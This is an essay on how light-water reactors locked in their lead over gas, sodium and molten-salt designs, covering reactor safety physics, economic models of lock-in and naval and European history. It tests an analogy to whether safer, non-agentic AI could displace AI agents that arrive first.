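# Light-water reactor dominance and other cases of safer technical designs arriving too late

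## How reactors overheat, what passive safety means, and the argument to be tested

A light-water reactor (LWR) is a nuclear reactor that uses ordinary water both to carry heat out of its core and to slow down neutrons. Most of the world's power reactors are LWRs. The design grew out of American work on submarine propulsion, and in the first decades of nuclear power it had serious rivals that used gas, heavy water, liquid sodium or molten salt. Some engineers thought that one or another of these rivals was safer, and some still do, but none holds more than a small share of the market today. The LWR is a familiar example of an early technical choice that became very hard to undo. The same could happen with artificial intelligence (AI), where a safer kind of system might arrive after a riskier kind has spread. How far the comparison holds depends first on what "safer" means for a reactor, which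 takes a little physics to explain.

### Fission, moderators and coolants

A reactor gets its heat from fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, usually uranium-235, and the nucleus splits into two lighter fragments, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. If on average exactly one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction holds steady and the reactor is "critical". In LWR fuel only 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013), and the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons hardly ever split. The lighter fragments, called fission products, include radioactive iodine-131, caesium-137 and strontium-90.

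Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A moderator is a material made of light atoms that slows neutrons through repeated collisions. The coolant is the fluid that carries heat away. Ordinary water does both jobs well, but it also absorbs a fair number of neutrons, so an LWR needs enriched fuel, which contains more uranium-235 than the 0.72 per cent in natural uranium. Graphite and heavy water (water whose hydrogen is almost all the heavier isotope, deuterium) absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them as moderators can run on natural uranium. A fast reactor has no moderator and runs on fast neutrons.

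Reactor types are named after these combinations. The table draws mainly on *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, the 2023 edition of the reactor vocabulary kept by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy.

| Family | Coolant | Moderator | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water under high pressure | The same water | The pressurized water reactor (PWR) keeps its water liquid and makes steam in a separate loop; the boiling water reactor makes steam in the core |
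| Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Heavy water | Can run on unenriched uranium |
| Gas-graphite | Carbon dioxide, or helium in the high-temperature version | Graphite | The high-temperature version seals its fuel in coated particles that tolerate great heat |
| Sodium-cooled fast | Liquid sodium near atmospheric pressure | None | Can serve as a breeder reactor, which makes more fissile fuel than it consumes |
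| Molten salt | Molten salt | Often graphite; none in fast versions | In many designs the fuel itself is dissolved in the salt |

Gas-cooled reactors made up about 3 per cent of the world's commercial reactors when the IAEA compiled these terms, and most were British plants nearing retirement.

### Scram and reactivity feedback

Operators control the chain reaction mainly with rods of neutron-absorbing material. Inserting all the rods quickly shuts the reactor down, which engineers call a scram.

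Rods are only one influence on the reaction. Physicists write *k* for the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the one before, and define reactivity as (*k* − 1)/*k*. It is zero when power is steady, positive when power is rising and negative when power is falling. The training text *Reactor Operation* lists the temperature of the fuel and coolant among the things that change reactivity, along with rod position, dissolved neutron absorbers, and the xenon and samarium that fission leaves behind. Power affects temperature, which in turn affects power, and this loop is called reactivity feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change in power. For example, when fuel gets hotter, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons, which reduces power. An LWR also has negative feedback from its water, which is a poorer moderator when it boils or expands. Positive feedback amplifies a change.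 The Soviet design at Chernobyl used a graphite moderator with water coolant, so boiling removed a neutron absorber while leaving the moderator in place, and power went up.

Strong negative feedback can end a chain reaction with no rods and no operator. It has no effect on the heat that comes afterwards.

### Decay heat

About 7 per cent of the energy from an average fission is released later, as the fission products decay. No control system can speed up or stop this decay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, contrasts this with a fossil-fuel plant, where heat production ends with combustion and only the heat already in the metal remains. In a reactor, the fission products keep heating the fuel after fission stops, and the fuel eventually melts if nothing carries the heat away.

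The amount of decay heat depends on how long the reactor has run and at what power. The handbook gives round numbers, and the worked examples in the American Nuclear Society's engineering standard, *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors*, give more careful ones. The figures below apply both to a core with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts (MW), enough for an electrical generator of roughly 1,000 MW.

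| Time after shutdown | Share of full power, American Nuclear Society | Heat from a 3,000 MW core | Share of full power, U.S. Department of Energy | Heat from a 3,000 MW core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At shutdown (one second, in the standard) | 6.07% | 182 MW | about 7% | 210 MW |
| One hour | about 1.3% | 40 MW | about 2% | 60 MW |
| One day | about 0.6% | 17.5 MW | about 1% | 30 MW |

The standard tabulates heat at powers of ten in seconds, so the values for an hour and a day are interpolated, the latter between two separate examples. They are accurate enough for this argument. Forty megawatts will boil away more than 60 tonnes an hour of water that is already at boiling point.

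It is easy to underestimate how long decay heat lasts. The handbook suggests, as a rough approximation, treating the whole core as if it had a single half-life, and works an example in which 8.4 MW of decay heat halves every hour. After twelve hours that leaves about 2 kilowatts, roughly the power of a domestic kettle. Interpolating in the standard's tables for a reactor of the same power (120 MW) gives about 800 kilowatts, 400 times as much. A real core contains hundreds of radioactive species with half-lives from seconds to years. The short-lived ones decay first, so the remaining heat falls more and more slowly, which a single half-life cannot represent.

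The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 was a decay-heat accident. Units 1, 2 and 3, all boiling water reactors, shut down automatically when the earthquake hit. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, and diesel generators started within about a minute. The tsunami began to arrive 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, switchgear and batteries. The timeline in the National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) shows that Unit 1 had lost alternating current at 51 minutes and battery power at 60. *Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, puts the decay heat at about that time at 1.5 per cent of full power, or 22 MW in Unit 1 and 33 MW in each of the other two.

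The National Research Council estimated that Unit 1's fuel began to suffer damage between four and seven hours after the earthquake. Unit 3's batteries had survived the flood, and its core remained undamaged for about a day and a half. Unit 2's backup cooling system seems to have run for about 70 hours without the power to control it, and core damage followed soon after it stopped. The chain reaction had stopped in all three reactors at the start, but their cores still largely melted, Unit 1's within a day of the scram and the other two later. When people call a reactor design safer, much of what they mean is that it would get through hours like these without electricity.

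### Active, passive and inherent safety

By the 1980s reactor designers were using "passive" and "inherently safe" loosely and often inconsistently, so specialists met at Västerås in Sweden in 1988 to define the terms. The meeting led to the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). One of its drafting rules, a "sanity test", excluded any definition under which the plants at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl would have counted as inherently safe, given what people knew before the accidents.

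Inherent safety, in this vocabulary, means that the choice of materials or the basic design concept has eliminated a particular hazard. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong. This protection is absolute, but it covers only that hazard. A reactor's many hazards include fission products and their decay heat, possible power surges, and energy that high temperature, high pressure or chemical reactions could release. A plant would have to eliminate all of its hazards to be inherently safe without qualification, which the IAEA judged apparently impossible for power reactors of practical size. The IAEA's 2023 vocabulary still advises against describing a whole plant as inherently safe, and against the term "walk away safe".

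Where a hazard remains, engineers have to add something to contain it. Active safety relies on outside power, signals or forces, as a motor-driven pump does. Passive safety relies on gravity, natural circulation, the properties of materials or energy stored in the system. The 1991 document sorts passive systems into four grades:

- Category A: nothing moves, neither machinery nor fluid. The metal cladding around the fuel is an example, and so is a core that loses its heat by conduction and radiation alone.
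- Category B: fluid moves, driven by differences in heat or pressure, but no mechanical part does.
- Category C: mechanical parts move as well, such as a check valve that opens when the pressure on one side falls.
- Category D: a signal from outside starts the process, which then runs passively. The energy for starting it must come from a store such as a battery, and it must start without a human hand.

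A tank of water above the core can fall into almost any of these categories. The system is in category D if a battery-powered valve has to open on a signal before the water can run down. It is in category C if the valve is instead a check valve held shut by the reactor's own pressure, and in category B if there is no valve and only a balance of pressures keeps the water out. But if the valve needs mains electricity or an operator to turn it, the 1991 rules class the whole system as active, even though gravity moves the water. The IAEA's 2023 definition of a passive system allows manual initiation, which the 1991 criteria for category D exclude, so the tank with the hand-operated valve may now count as passive.

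The grades do not rank reliability. During the drafting, some participants objected to calling a check valve passive because they doubted it would always work. The group decided to define passivity by principle of operation and treat reliability separately. That seems right, but it makes "passive" a weaker recommendation than it sounds.

The isolation condenser at Fukushima's Unit 1 shows how weak passive safety can be. It takes steam from the reactor, condenses it and returns the water without a pump. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as running entirely on natural circulation once motor-operated valves have opened. The National Research Council's timeline lists its performance at Unit 1 as "Failed on loss of AC and DC power". This kind of system sits at or near category D on the 1991 scheme, where the weak point is the part that is not passive, in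 this case the valves.

The coolant in a sodium-cooled reactor normally stays several hundred degrees below its boiling point without being pressurized. Because it works near atmospheric pressure, a broken pipe would not release a burst of high-pressure coolant. The sodium could still boil in a severe enough accident, although people sometimes say it cannot, so this margin does not count as inherent safety in the strict sense. Hot sodium also burns in air and reacts violently with water, so replacing water with sodium removes a pressure hazard but adds a chemical one. Light-water reactors have chemical hazards too. Their zirconium fuel cladding reacts with steam when it gets hot enough, and the hydrogen from that reaction blew apart reactor buildings at Fukushima.

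LWRs have passive safety features too, so the difference between them and alternative designs is not simply active versus passive. The IAEA describes the power reactors of 1991 as combining inherent characteristics with active and passive systems, and it cites a 1961 report on the inherent safety features of the pressurized water reactor aboard the merchant ship *Savannah*. Control rods that fall into the core under gravity are a category D system. It is more useful to compare two reactors hazard by hazard, and the results can easily be mixed.

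### Core damage frequency

As a single measure of risk, engineers generally use core damage frequency, the calculated chance per reactor-year of an accident that damages the fuel in the core. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that every safeguard then fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power once in twenty years, that its diesel generators then all fail one time in a thousand, and that its staff fail to restore power in time in one such case out of five. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000 per year. Analysts add the results for all the listed events to get the core damage frequency. If the total were one in 100,000, a fleet of 400 such reactors would have one damaged core every 250 years on average.

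The result of the multiplication is only as accurate as its inputs, and it can be badly wrong when a single cause defeats several defences at once. At Fukushima, the flood disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators, by the World Nuclear Association's count, and submerged switchgear and batteries. The IAEA's drafters had a related worry that numerical criteria in general depend on assumptions and computer programs, so they kept their own definitions qualitative.

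Core damage frequency is also hard to compare across reactor families. A design with decades of operating records has measured failure rates, while one that exists mostly on paper has only estimates, often from the people who want to build it. In a molten-salt reactor the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage" needs a new definition before anyone can calculate its frequency.

### The argument

Non-agentic AI is AI built to explain and predict, with no goals of its own in the world. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed one such system, called "Scientist AI". The reactor history is relevant because any non-agentic system would have to compete with AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals with little human direction. Companies already sell these agents, and people already use them.

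The argument from reactors to AI has four premises:

1. Early adoption gives a technology an advantage that grows with use.
2. A safer alternative to the light-water reactor existed, or was within reach.
3. That alternative lost because it came late or suffered neglect, and not because it was a worse reactor.
4. AI is like nuclear power in the respects that matter.

The argument's conclusion is that a safer, non-agentic kind of AI will probably fail to displace AI agents if it arrives after they are established, so those who want it to succeed need to develop it early.

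The historical argument depends mostly on the second and third premises, and people who accept one often go on to accept the other. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, argues that light water benefited from lock-in, the state in which a technology's accumulated advantage keeps rivals out. He attributes its dominance to military needs and energy politics rather than inherent superiority. He faults the LWR for wasting fuel and handling waste poorly, but he does not claim that its rivals were safer, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still reject premise 2.

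There is direct evidence against premise 3. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the U.S. Department of Energy, reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw American nuclear development, tried several reactor types in experimental and demonstration plants, and that light water proved the most economical and reliable. The study also contains evidence for the premise. The Commission narrowed the choice of reactor types before commercial competition began, and by the time the first full-scale commercial LWRs came online, utilities had already ordered 70,000 MW of new nuclear capacity with almost no real cost or operating data.

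The argument depends heavily on why sodium and gas reactors were "worse". If they cost more and broke down more often because few people had built them, their poor record is what premise 1 predicts, and it doesn't undermine premise 3. If the cause was that sodium burns, or that gas carries heat less well than water, then they lost on their merits and the analogy is much weaker. A record of costs and breakdowns alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same record.

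## How an early lead can decide between technologies

Economists call the growing advantage in premise 1 increasing returns to adoption. Technologies gain it as engineers learn from each unit and users train on it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out what happens when two such technologies compete. He published the famous version of the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. Economists had generally assumed that the market's choice was the best technology.

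### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment gives out, so they can't wait. They know what return A and B would each give them today and choose the higher one. They don't benefit from later improvements to the technology they bought, but their purchase adds to experience with it and raises the return for its next buyer. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price of either to win customers.

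*Path Dependence*, Douglas Puffert's survey of the field, reproduces Arthur's numbers for a choice between two technologies, A and B. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. At the start, a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value. At first all buyers choose the technology they prefer. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead is worth more than 2, so every later buyer chooses A, even those who prefer B, and the gap keeps widening. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead. In general, the lead must exceed the strength of the preference divided by the gain per adoption.

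To an observer who doesn't know the order in which buyers will arrive, A's lead rises or falls at random by one with each purchase, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Arthur used the standard mathematics of random walks to show that, with probability one, the lead will eventually reach one limit or the other. In this example that takes just over 400 buyers on average, and either technology is equally likely to win. If the buyers who like A were keener, so that B needed a lead of 30 to convert them while A still needed a lead of only 20 to convert the others, A would win with probability 30/(20 + 30), or about 60 per cent. B would still have about a 40 per cent chance of taking the whole market.

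The result depends on returns that keep rising. If learning runs out and payoffs level off, both technologies can share the market. If popularity makes a technology more expensive, as when dam builders use up the best sites, the market always splits. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market for this reason, which complicates applying the model to nuclear power. But he was comparing nuclear with coal and hydroelectricity, and competition between reactor types could work differently. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) applies the model to reactor types. It cites an estimate that the first completed plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent and the second by a further 4, which suggests that builders did learn from experience but that the gains shrank quickly.

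### What it costs to catch up

A poor outcome can occur without chance. In another version of the model, all buyers are alike, and one technology starts out better while the other improves faster. Suppose that design A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 1 for each past adoption of A, and design B is worth 4, plus 2 for each past adoption of B.

| Past adoptions of the same design | A pays the next buyer | B pays the next buyer |
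|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 |
| 20 | 30 | 44 |

A is worth 10 to the first buyer and B is worth 4, so the buyer picks A. Each adoption raises A's value by 1, so the second buyer compares 11 with 4, and the eleventh compares 20 with 4. B would be worth 24 if it had ten earlier adoptions, but nobody adopts it because A is the better choice for each buyer in turn.

Design A gives the higher total payoff if there will be fewer than 13 buyers, the two designs tie at 13, and B gives the higher total if there will be more than 13.

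If somebody decides to bring B level after ten adoptions of A, the first buyer of B needs a subsidy of 16, the difference between A's payoff of 20 and B's payoff of 4. That purchase raises B's payoff to 6, so the next buyer needs 14, the one after that 12, and the eighth only 2. The subsidies total 72 units, and the ninth buyer gets 20 from either design. Before anyone had bought A, bringing B level would have taken 12 units spread over three buyers. The total subsidy grows roughly with the square of the initial gap in payoffs, so after a hundred adoptions of A it would take 2,862 units and 53 buyers.

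A subsidy too small to close the gap for even one buyer has no effect. Arthur therefore advised a government with a clear favourite to intervene in its favour at the outset. He added that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to predict, so the government may not know which one to favour.

### When nobody knows which design is better

Buyers in these examples know how much they would gain from each design. Nobody knows this about a new kind of reactor, which is another reason the better design can lose. Cowan likens the problem to a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. A player who doesn't know the rates can learn about an arm only by pulling it, and each pull uses a turn that could have gone to another arm.

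In a hypothetical example, design A is known to work well six times in ten. Design B works well either eight times in ten or two times in ten, and experts think the two rates are equally likely. A buyer who cares only about the next plant expects B to work well five times in ten, so buys A. If all buyers think this way, nobody ever tries B.

A central planner who cares about the whole series of plants would do better. Suppose the planner values each plant's benefits at a tenth less than those of the plant before. The planner should then try B first, because a success would reveal a design worth repeating many times. But if the first B fails, the chance that B is the good version drops from 50 to 20 per cent, and its expected success rate drops to 32 per cent. The planner should then switch to A and stay there, since building A gives no new information about B and so no reason to return to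 it. Even this best policy can end with the worse design, because if B is the good version, it has a 20 per cent chance of being dropped after its first plant and a 25 per cent chance of being dropped at some point.

In *Tortoises and Hares*, Cowan (1991) reached the same two conclusions with a fuller model: central control raises the expected value of the whole process, but one technology, not necessarily the best, still comes to dominate. In his model, each trial also improves the technology, so the design that gets tried improves relative to the others while people grow more certain about it.

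Competing firms may not run the experiments that a planner would order. *Competing Bandits* (2020) models two firms that learn only from the users who choose them. Strong competition discouraged the firms from exploring, because exploring means sometimes giving a user the option that looks worse. They explored better when competition was weaker.

### Telling lock-in from other explanations

A technology can also hold its market because it is better. If so, it should win even where it had no head start, and a better latecomer should be able to overtake it. The VHS videocassette's victory over Sony's Betamax fits this description. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines with a longer playing time went on sale there in 1977 and outsold it within months. VHS also won in Europe and Japan. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists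 Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS won on merit. Puffert cites research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. Both accounts may be right, with longer playing time giving VHS its lead and increasing returns then driving Betamax from the market.

Under lock-in, by contrast, local history can lead different places to settle on different designs, as happened with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Spain's gauge still differs from France's. Many railway engineers would choose a broader gauge than today's most common one if they could start again, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting.

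Sunk costs can look like lock-in. Keeping an old plant makes sense if running it costs less than building and running a new one, but that reason ends when the plant wears out. Continuing to invest in the old technology merely because of past spending is an error. To identify that error, a historian needs documents showing that managers refused to switch because of past spending, even though forward-looking estimates favoured switching. A simpler test for sunk costs in general is to look at buyers who own nothing yet. If they also choose the incumbent, its owners' past spending can't be the whole explanation. For example, new railways have nearly always copied the track gauge of the lines they connect to, even though no gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use.

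Finally, a law may keep the rival out or make it more expensive. If so, the rival should spread soon after the law changes. British railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although Puffert reports an estimate that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Regulations required the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the wagons were replaced. The state nationalized both railways and collieries after the Second World War, and the old wagons soon disappeared. But nationalization removed the legal obstacle and the coordination problem together, so we can't tell from this case how much each had mattered.

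For reactors, the most useful evidence would be how the designs compare in cost and reliability once equal numbers of each have been built, and what countries that started with a different design went on to choose.

### Which outcomes count as mistakes

Economists call the lasting influence of early choices path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that it is everywhere, but they deny that it often leads to errors, and they distinguish three degrees:

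- First degree: the early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life.
- Second degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- Third degree: the choice was worse, the information to see this was available, and a feasible arrangement for doing better existed, but people did not use it.

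Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as an error, and they think it is rare because anyone who knows of a better path can profit from it. In the worked example, an owner of design B could spend 12 units on the first three buyers and recover the money from later ones. An owner of A could offer subsidies too, but if both expect thirty buyers, B's owner can afford to bid more because B will generate 990 units of value and A only 735. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that buyers who understood the payoffs would all want to buy last. Some arrangement outside the model must therefore get the first ones to buy, and the two economists suggest that the same arrangement could steer everyone to the better design.

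Liebowitz and Margolis report part of Arthur's answer from correspondence, which was that he meant each payoff to depend only on how many people had adopted before. This rules out their reading of his table in which early buyers share in later gains, but not an owner who subsidizes the first buyers. Arthur's better defence is that he assumed nobody owned the technologies. Foresight may not prevent lock-in either. Arthur had already argued in 1989 that rational expectations about what others will choose can make it worse, since buyers who expect A to win have a reason to pick A. In a foreword to Arthur's collected papers, Kenneth Arrow said that the approach applies where people's expectations rest on limited information. People usually have limited information about new technologies, but this also makes many of the resulting losses second-degree in Liebowitz and Margolis's classification.

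Paul David, an economic historian, made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of path dependence, and Liebowitz and Margolis showed that much of the evidence for a superior rival keyboard was dubious. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), David objects to treating the third degree of path dependence as a category. If people knew of a better arrangement and would gain from it even after paying all the costs of switching, they would already have switched, so such cases would be "as scarce as hens' teeth". He uses "lock-in" for any stable state that a system can't leave without an outside shock, whether or not that state is bad.

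David also argues that the loss from switching may itself have been avoidable. The worked example supports this. With thirty buyers, switching to B after ten adoptions of A yields 605 units, less than the 735 from staying with A. Staying is the right decision at that point, but a different start would have yielded 255 units more than staying. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that loss an error only if someone at the start could have known how fast B would improve and could have acted on it. For David, the loss matters in either case because it is a reason to delay commitment and learn more first. He lists light-water reactors among the cases where the pioneers acted deliberately, and reasonably in line with the profit motive, without considering the larger system that others would build around their choice.

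David's argument about policy is stronger, because a government deciding when to commit to a technology needs to know how much harm a choice it later regrets could do, whether or not anyone is to blame. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a model can show only that lock-in to a worse technology is possible. Anyone who claims that it happened has to show that the alternative was better.

### When the harm falls on other people

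The losses discussed so far fall on buyers. A reactor accident also harms people who never chose the reactor, which weakens the case for leaving the remedy to the market. Liebowitz and Margolis define third-degree path dependence in terms of total social benefit, so harm to neighbours counts. But the owner who is supposed to get the better design adopted can recover only what buyers will pay.

Suppose that A gives each buyer 10 units of benefit plus 1 per past adoption, as before, and B now gives 8 plus 1 per past adoption. Each A does 5 units of expected harm to neighbours and each B does 1. Over thirty buyers, A is worth 735 units to those who buy it and B only 675, so A's owner can outbid B's. After subtracting the harm, A is worth 585 to society and B 645, so foresight and ownership favour the more harmful design in this case.

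Charging buyers for the harm would correct this if the charge began early enough. The first buyer would compare 5 with 7 and choose B. After three adoptions of A, the same charge would no longer change anyone's choice, although it might still push A's manufacturers to make it safer. By then, in this example, staying with A is also better for society, because the experience gained with A is worth more than the harm that B would avoid.

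Pest control is a real case in which one user's choice of technology imposes costs on neighbours. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Gunby on farmers who could replace some chemicals with predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from nearby fields often makes this impossible, so a farmer can't switch unless the neighbours do too, and persuading all of them can cost too much.

David complains that Liebowitz and Margolis borrowed their idea of a remediable outcome from the economist Oliver Williamson but left out his distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need public authority. That distinction matters a great deal when the harm falls on neighbours. A government might still have been able to promote a safer reactor that no seller could have promoted at a profit, if someone at the time had good reason to think it safer.

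## How the light-water reactor won

In Cowan's view, reactor history followed Arthur's model. The U.S. Navy developed light-water reactors for its submarines, so the design had a long head start when a civilian market opened, and it was entrenched before its rivals were ready. Cowan starts from the view that some of those rivals were better. He traces light water's success to a series of decisions by the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission, European governments and two American manufacturers, which did not all choose it for the same reasons.

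### The Navy's two reactors

An early report proposed an alloy of sodium and potassium as the coolant for a submarine reactor, but the Navy filed the report away (U.S. Naval Institute, 1970). In 1946 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist at Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, suggested that pressurized water could serve as both moderator and coolant in a power reactor. Hyman Rickover, the naval captain who led a small team studying reactors there, came to think this design was promising for the Navy.

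*Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) describes in detail what Rickover did next. Hewlett and Duncan, official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote the book at Rickover's suggestion, with free access to his files. They report that in the autumn of 1947 Clinton was still studying a gas-cooled power reactor, the project of a chemist named Daniels. Rickover predicted that technical difficulties would doom it and asked the engineers why they should continue with a project that had no future. By December the laboratory's whole reactor design group was working on pressurized water. The Daniels reactor never got beyond the design stage.

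Rickover also committed early to building the core with zirconium, a metal that resists corrosion by hot water. At the time it was very expensive and existed only in laboratory quantities. Earlier tests had suggested that it absorbed too many neutrons, but a Clinton physicist had just found that most of the absorption came from an impurity, hafnium. Nobody yet knew how to remove the hafnium cheaply, or whether the purified metal would still be strong. The Navy's contractors solved these problems, and civilian light-water reactors later used the zirconium technology they developed.

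Cowan writes that Rickover settled on water before his other studies were complete. This is certainly true of gas, which the Navy dropped in 1949, according to the Naval Submarine League, but it is less true of sodium. In 1948 the Commission's Argonne laboratory wanted to study water, gas and liquid metal on paper and then choose the most feasible. The Navy replied that only building and running a reactor could show whether it was practical, and pressed for simultaneous projects at rival companies. Westinghouse took water and General Electric took sodium. These parallel projects were close to what the planner in the slot-machine example would have ordered, at least for two of the three designs.

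The naval trial took engineers from both the gas-cooled and the sodium-cooled power-station projects before anyone could test the reactors. General Electric had been designing a sodium-cooled breeder reactor to generate electricity, and its managers told the Commission that they didn't have the staff to work on both the breeder and the submarine. A committee of senior scientists advising the Commission couldn't see why the submarine was urgent. But the Navy, alarmed by the size of the Soviet submarine fleet, eventually got its way, and General Electric never built the breeder.

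### Nautilus and Seawolf

The submarine *Nautilus*, powered by a water-cooled reactor, put to sea in January 1955. General Electric's land-based sodium prototype first ran that spring, more than two years after Westinghouse's water prototype. Sodium has to pass its heat to water to make steam, and even a slight leak between the two could be disastrous. The engineers therefore gave the steam generator tubes double walls and put mercury between the walls, so that mercury in the sodium, or steam in the mercury, would reveal a leak. Traces of mercury turned up in the sodium in July 1955.

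The sodium-cooled submarine *Seawolf* used sodium-potassium alloy instead of mercury between the walls. During a full-power run in August 1956, the alloy leaked and aggravated corrosion, which cracked the steam piping in two places. *Seawolf* began its first sea trials at reduced power in February 1957. Rickover had already told the Commission that he would replace its reactor with a water-cooled one. He wrote that sodium plants were expensive, complex, slow to repair and "susceptible to prolonged shut down as a result of even minor malfunctions".

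Hewlett and Duncan give evidence both that sodium was a worse coolant and that its development was only behind. The leaks came from the difficulty of keeping sodium and water apart, which any builder would have faced. But they also blame General Electric's laboratory, where scientists rather than engineers had led the early work, and which the company refused to devote entirely to Rickover's projects. They add that if *Nautilus* had failed, solving *Seawolf*'s problems would have been imperative. So sodium had a real drawback, and water's success removed the reason to spend money on fixing it. General Electric's engineers might have told the story differently, since the two historians saw it largely from the perspective of Rickover's office.

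From then on the Navy quickly gained experience with water reactors. The first core of *Nautilus* cost $4 million and drove the ship for 62,000 miles, and the third cost about $3 million and lasted for 140,000. That cut the core cost per mile from about $65 to about $21. Westinghouse designed the reactor for the next class of attack submarine without building a land prototype, because it was similar enough to earlier ones. Rickover also kept a troubled water-reactor project going at General Electric, partly to give Westinghouse a competitor. By the end of 1960, Cowan reports, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more.

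Gas-cooled reactors never had a similar trial at sea. In 1957 General Electric and two marine engineering firms concluded that a gas-cooled reactor offered the best hope of a plant light enough for a destroyer. Rickover's staff disputed the weight estimates and eventually killed the proposal. Rickover's technical judgement seemed correct to Hewlett and Duncan, but they also describe senior officers who doubted whether one group should decide which reactors the Navy would develop.

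### A power station in a hurry

The first large American civilian reactor also came out of the naval programme. Westinghouse and Rickover had been designing a reactor for an aircraft carrier, but the Eisenhower administration withdrew support for it in 1953. According to Cowan, Rickover fell back on building a civilian plant that would still teach him something useful for a later carrier. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and American officials did not want it to lead in civilian nuclear power too. The Commission preferred to do more research first but was overridden. Time's profile of Rickover, *The Man in Tempo 3*, called the decision a "quick turn-around". The plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, had a planned output of 60 MW and started up at the end of 1957.

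The people who made this choice did not think that they had found the cheapest design. The American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* gives the Commission's ranking of five reactor types by their long-term ability to compete:

1. The homogeneous reactor, with its fuel dissolved in liquid
2. The fast breeder
3. The boiling water reactor
4. The sodium-graphite reactor
5. The pressurized water reactor

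The type built at Shippingport ranked last, but it was attractive because Westinghouse and Rickover already knew how to build it. The Commission's ranking was a forecast based on very little experience. The Commission later built all five types, so the other four each got some public money and at least one plant, but none had orders comparable to the Navy's.

### Enriched uranium for Europe

American policy then extended light water's lead to Europe. Six countries founded Euratom, a joint atomic energy agency, in 1957. France had its own gas-graphite reactor and, Cowan writes, hoped Euratom would help spread it to the other members. Instead, Euratom signed an accord with the United States in 1958 that offered loans and enriched uranium for about 1,000 MW of American-designed plants.

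The supply of enriched uranium mattered as much as the loans. Light-water reactors needed it, while gas-graphite reactors could do without it. At the time, only the United States could supply it to Western buyers in quantity, from plants it had built for weapons. A European utility that chose light water would normally have had to worry about the price and security of its fuel, but the American government removed much of that worry by guaranteeing supply on favourable terms. Its subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States, which helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

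The bidding for Italy's Garigliano plant was the closest thing to a market test in these years. With help from the World Bank, the buyers invited bids from several countries, and General Electric's 150 MW boiling water reactor beat competitors that included gas-graphite designs. This is evidence in favour of light water, but the winning bid benefited from a government's cheap fuel and a manufacturer's ambitions, so it doesn't show which plant would have cost less without them.

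American and European buyers also treated each other's decisions as evidence for the light-water reactor. Cowan argues that American utilities gained confidence when Europeans proved willing to give up their own technology, and that Europeans then gained confidence from the rush of American orders. Neither group had much operating experience to judge by. This was a form of increasing returns in which each order made the next more likely by raising confidence in the reactor, without improving the reactor itself.

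### Selling reactors at a loss

In 1963 General Electric announced a plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey that would produce electricity for 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour. The Commission's figure the year before had been about 10 mills. Oyster Creek was a turnkey plant, meaning the manufacturer fixed the price before construction began and paid for any overrun. General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 plants on these terms and lost money on them.

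The turnkey plants were the kind of subsidy from a technology's owner that Liebowitz and Margolis expected and Arthur's model leaves out, so they don't fit well with an account in which small accidents decide the winner. Two large firms deliberately paid for a lead, and Cowan himself compares their contracts to the American government's subsidies in Europe. But the firms' ability to make such offers owed a great deal to the Navy, which had paid for much of their early experience with reactors.

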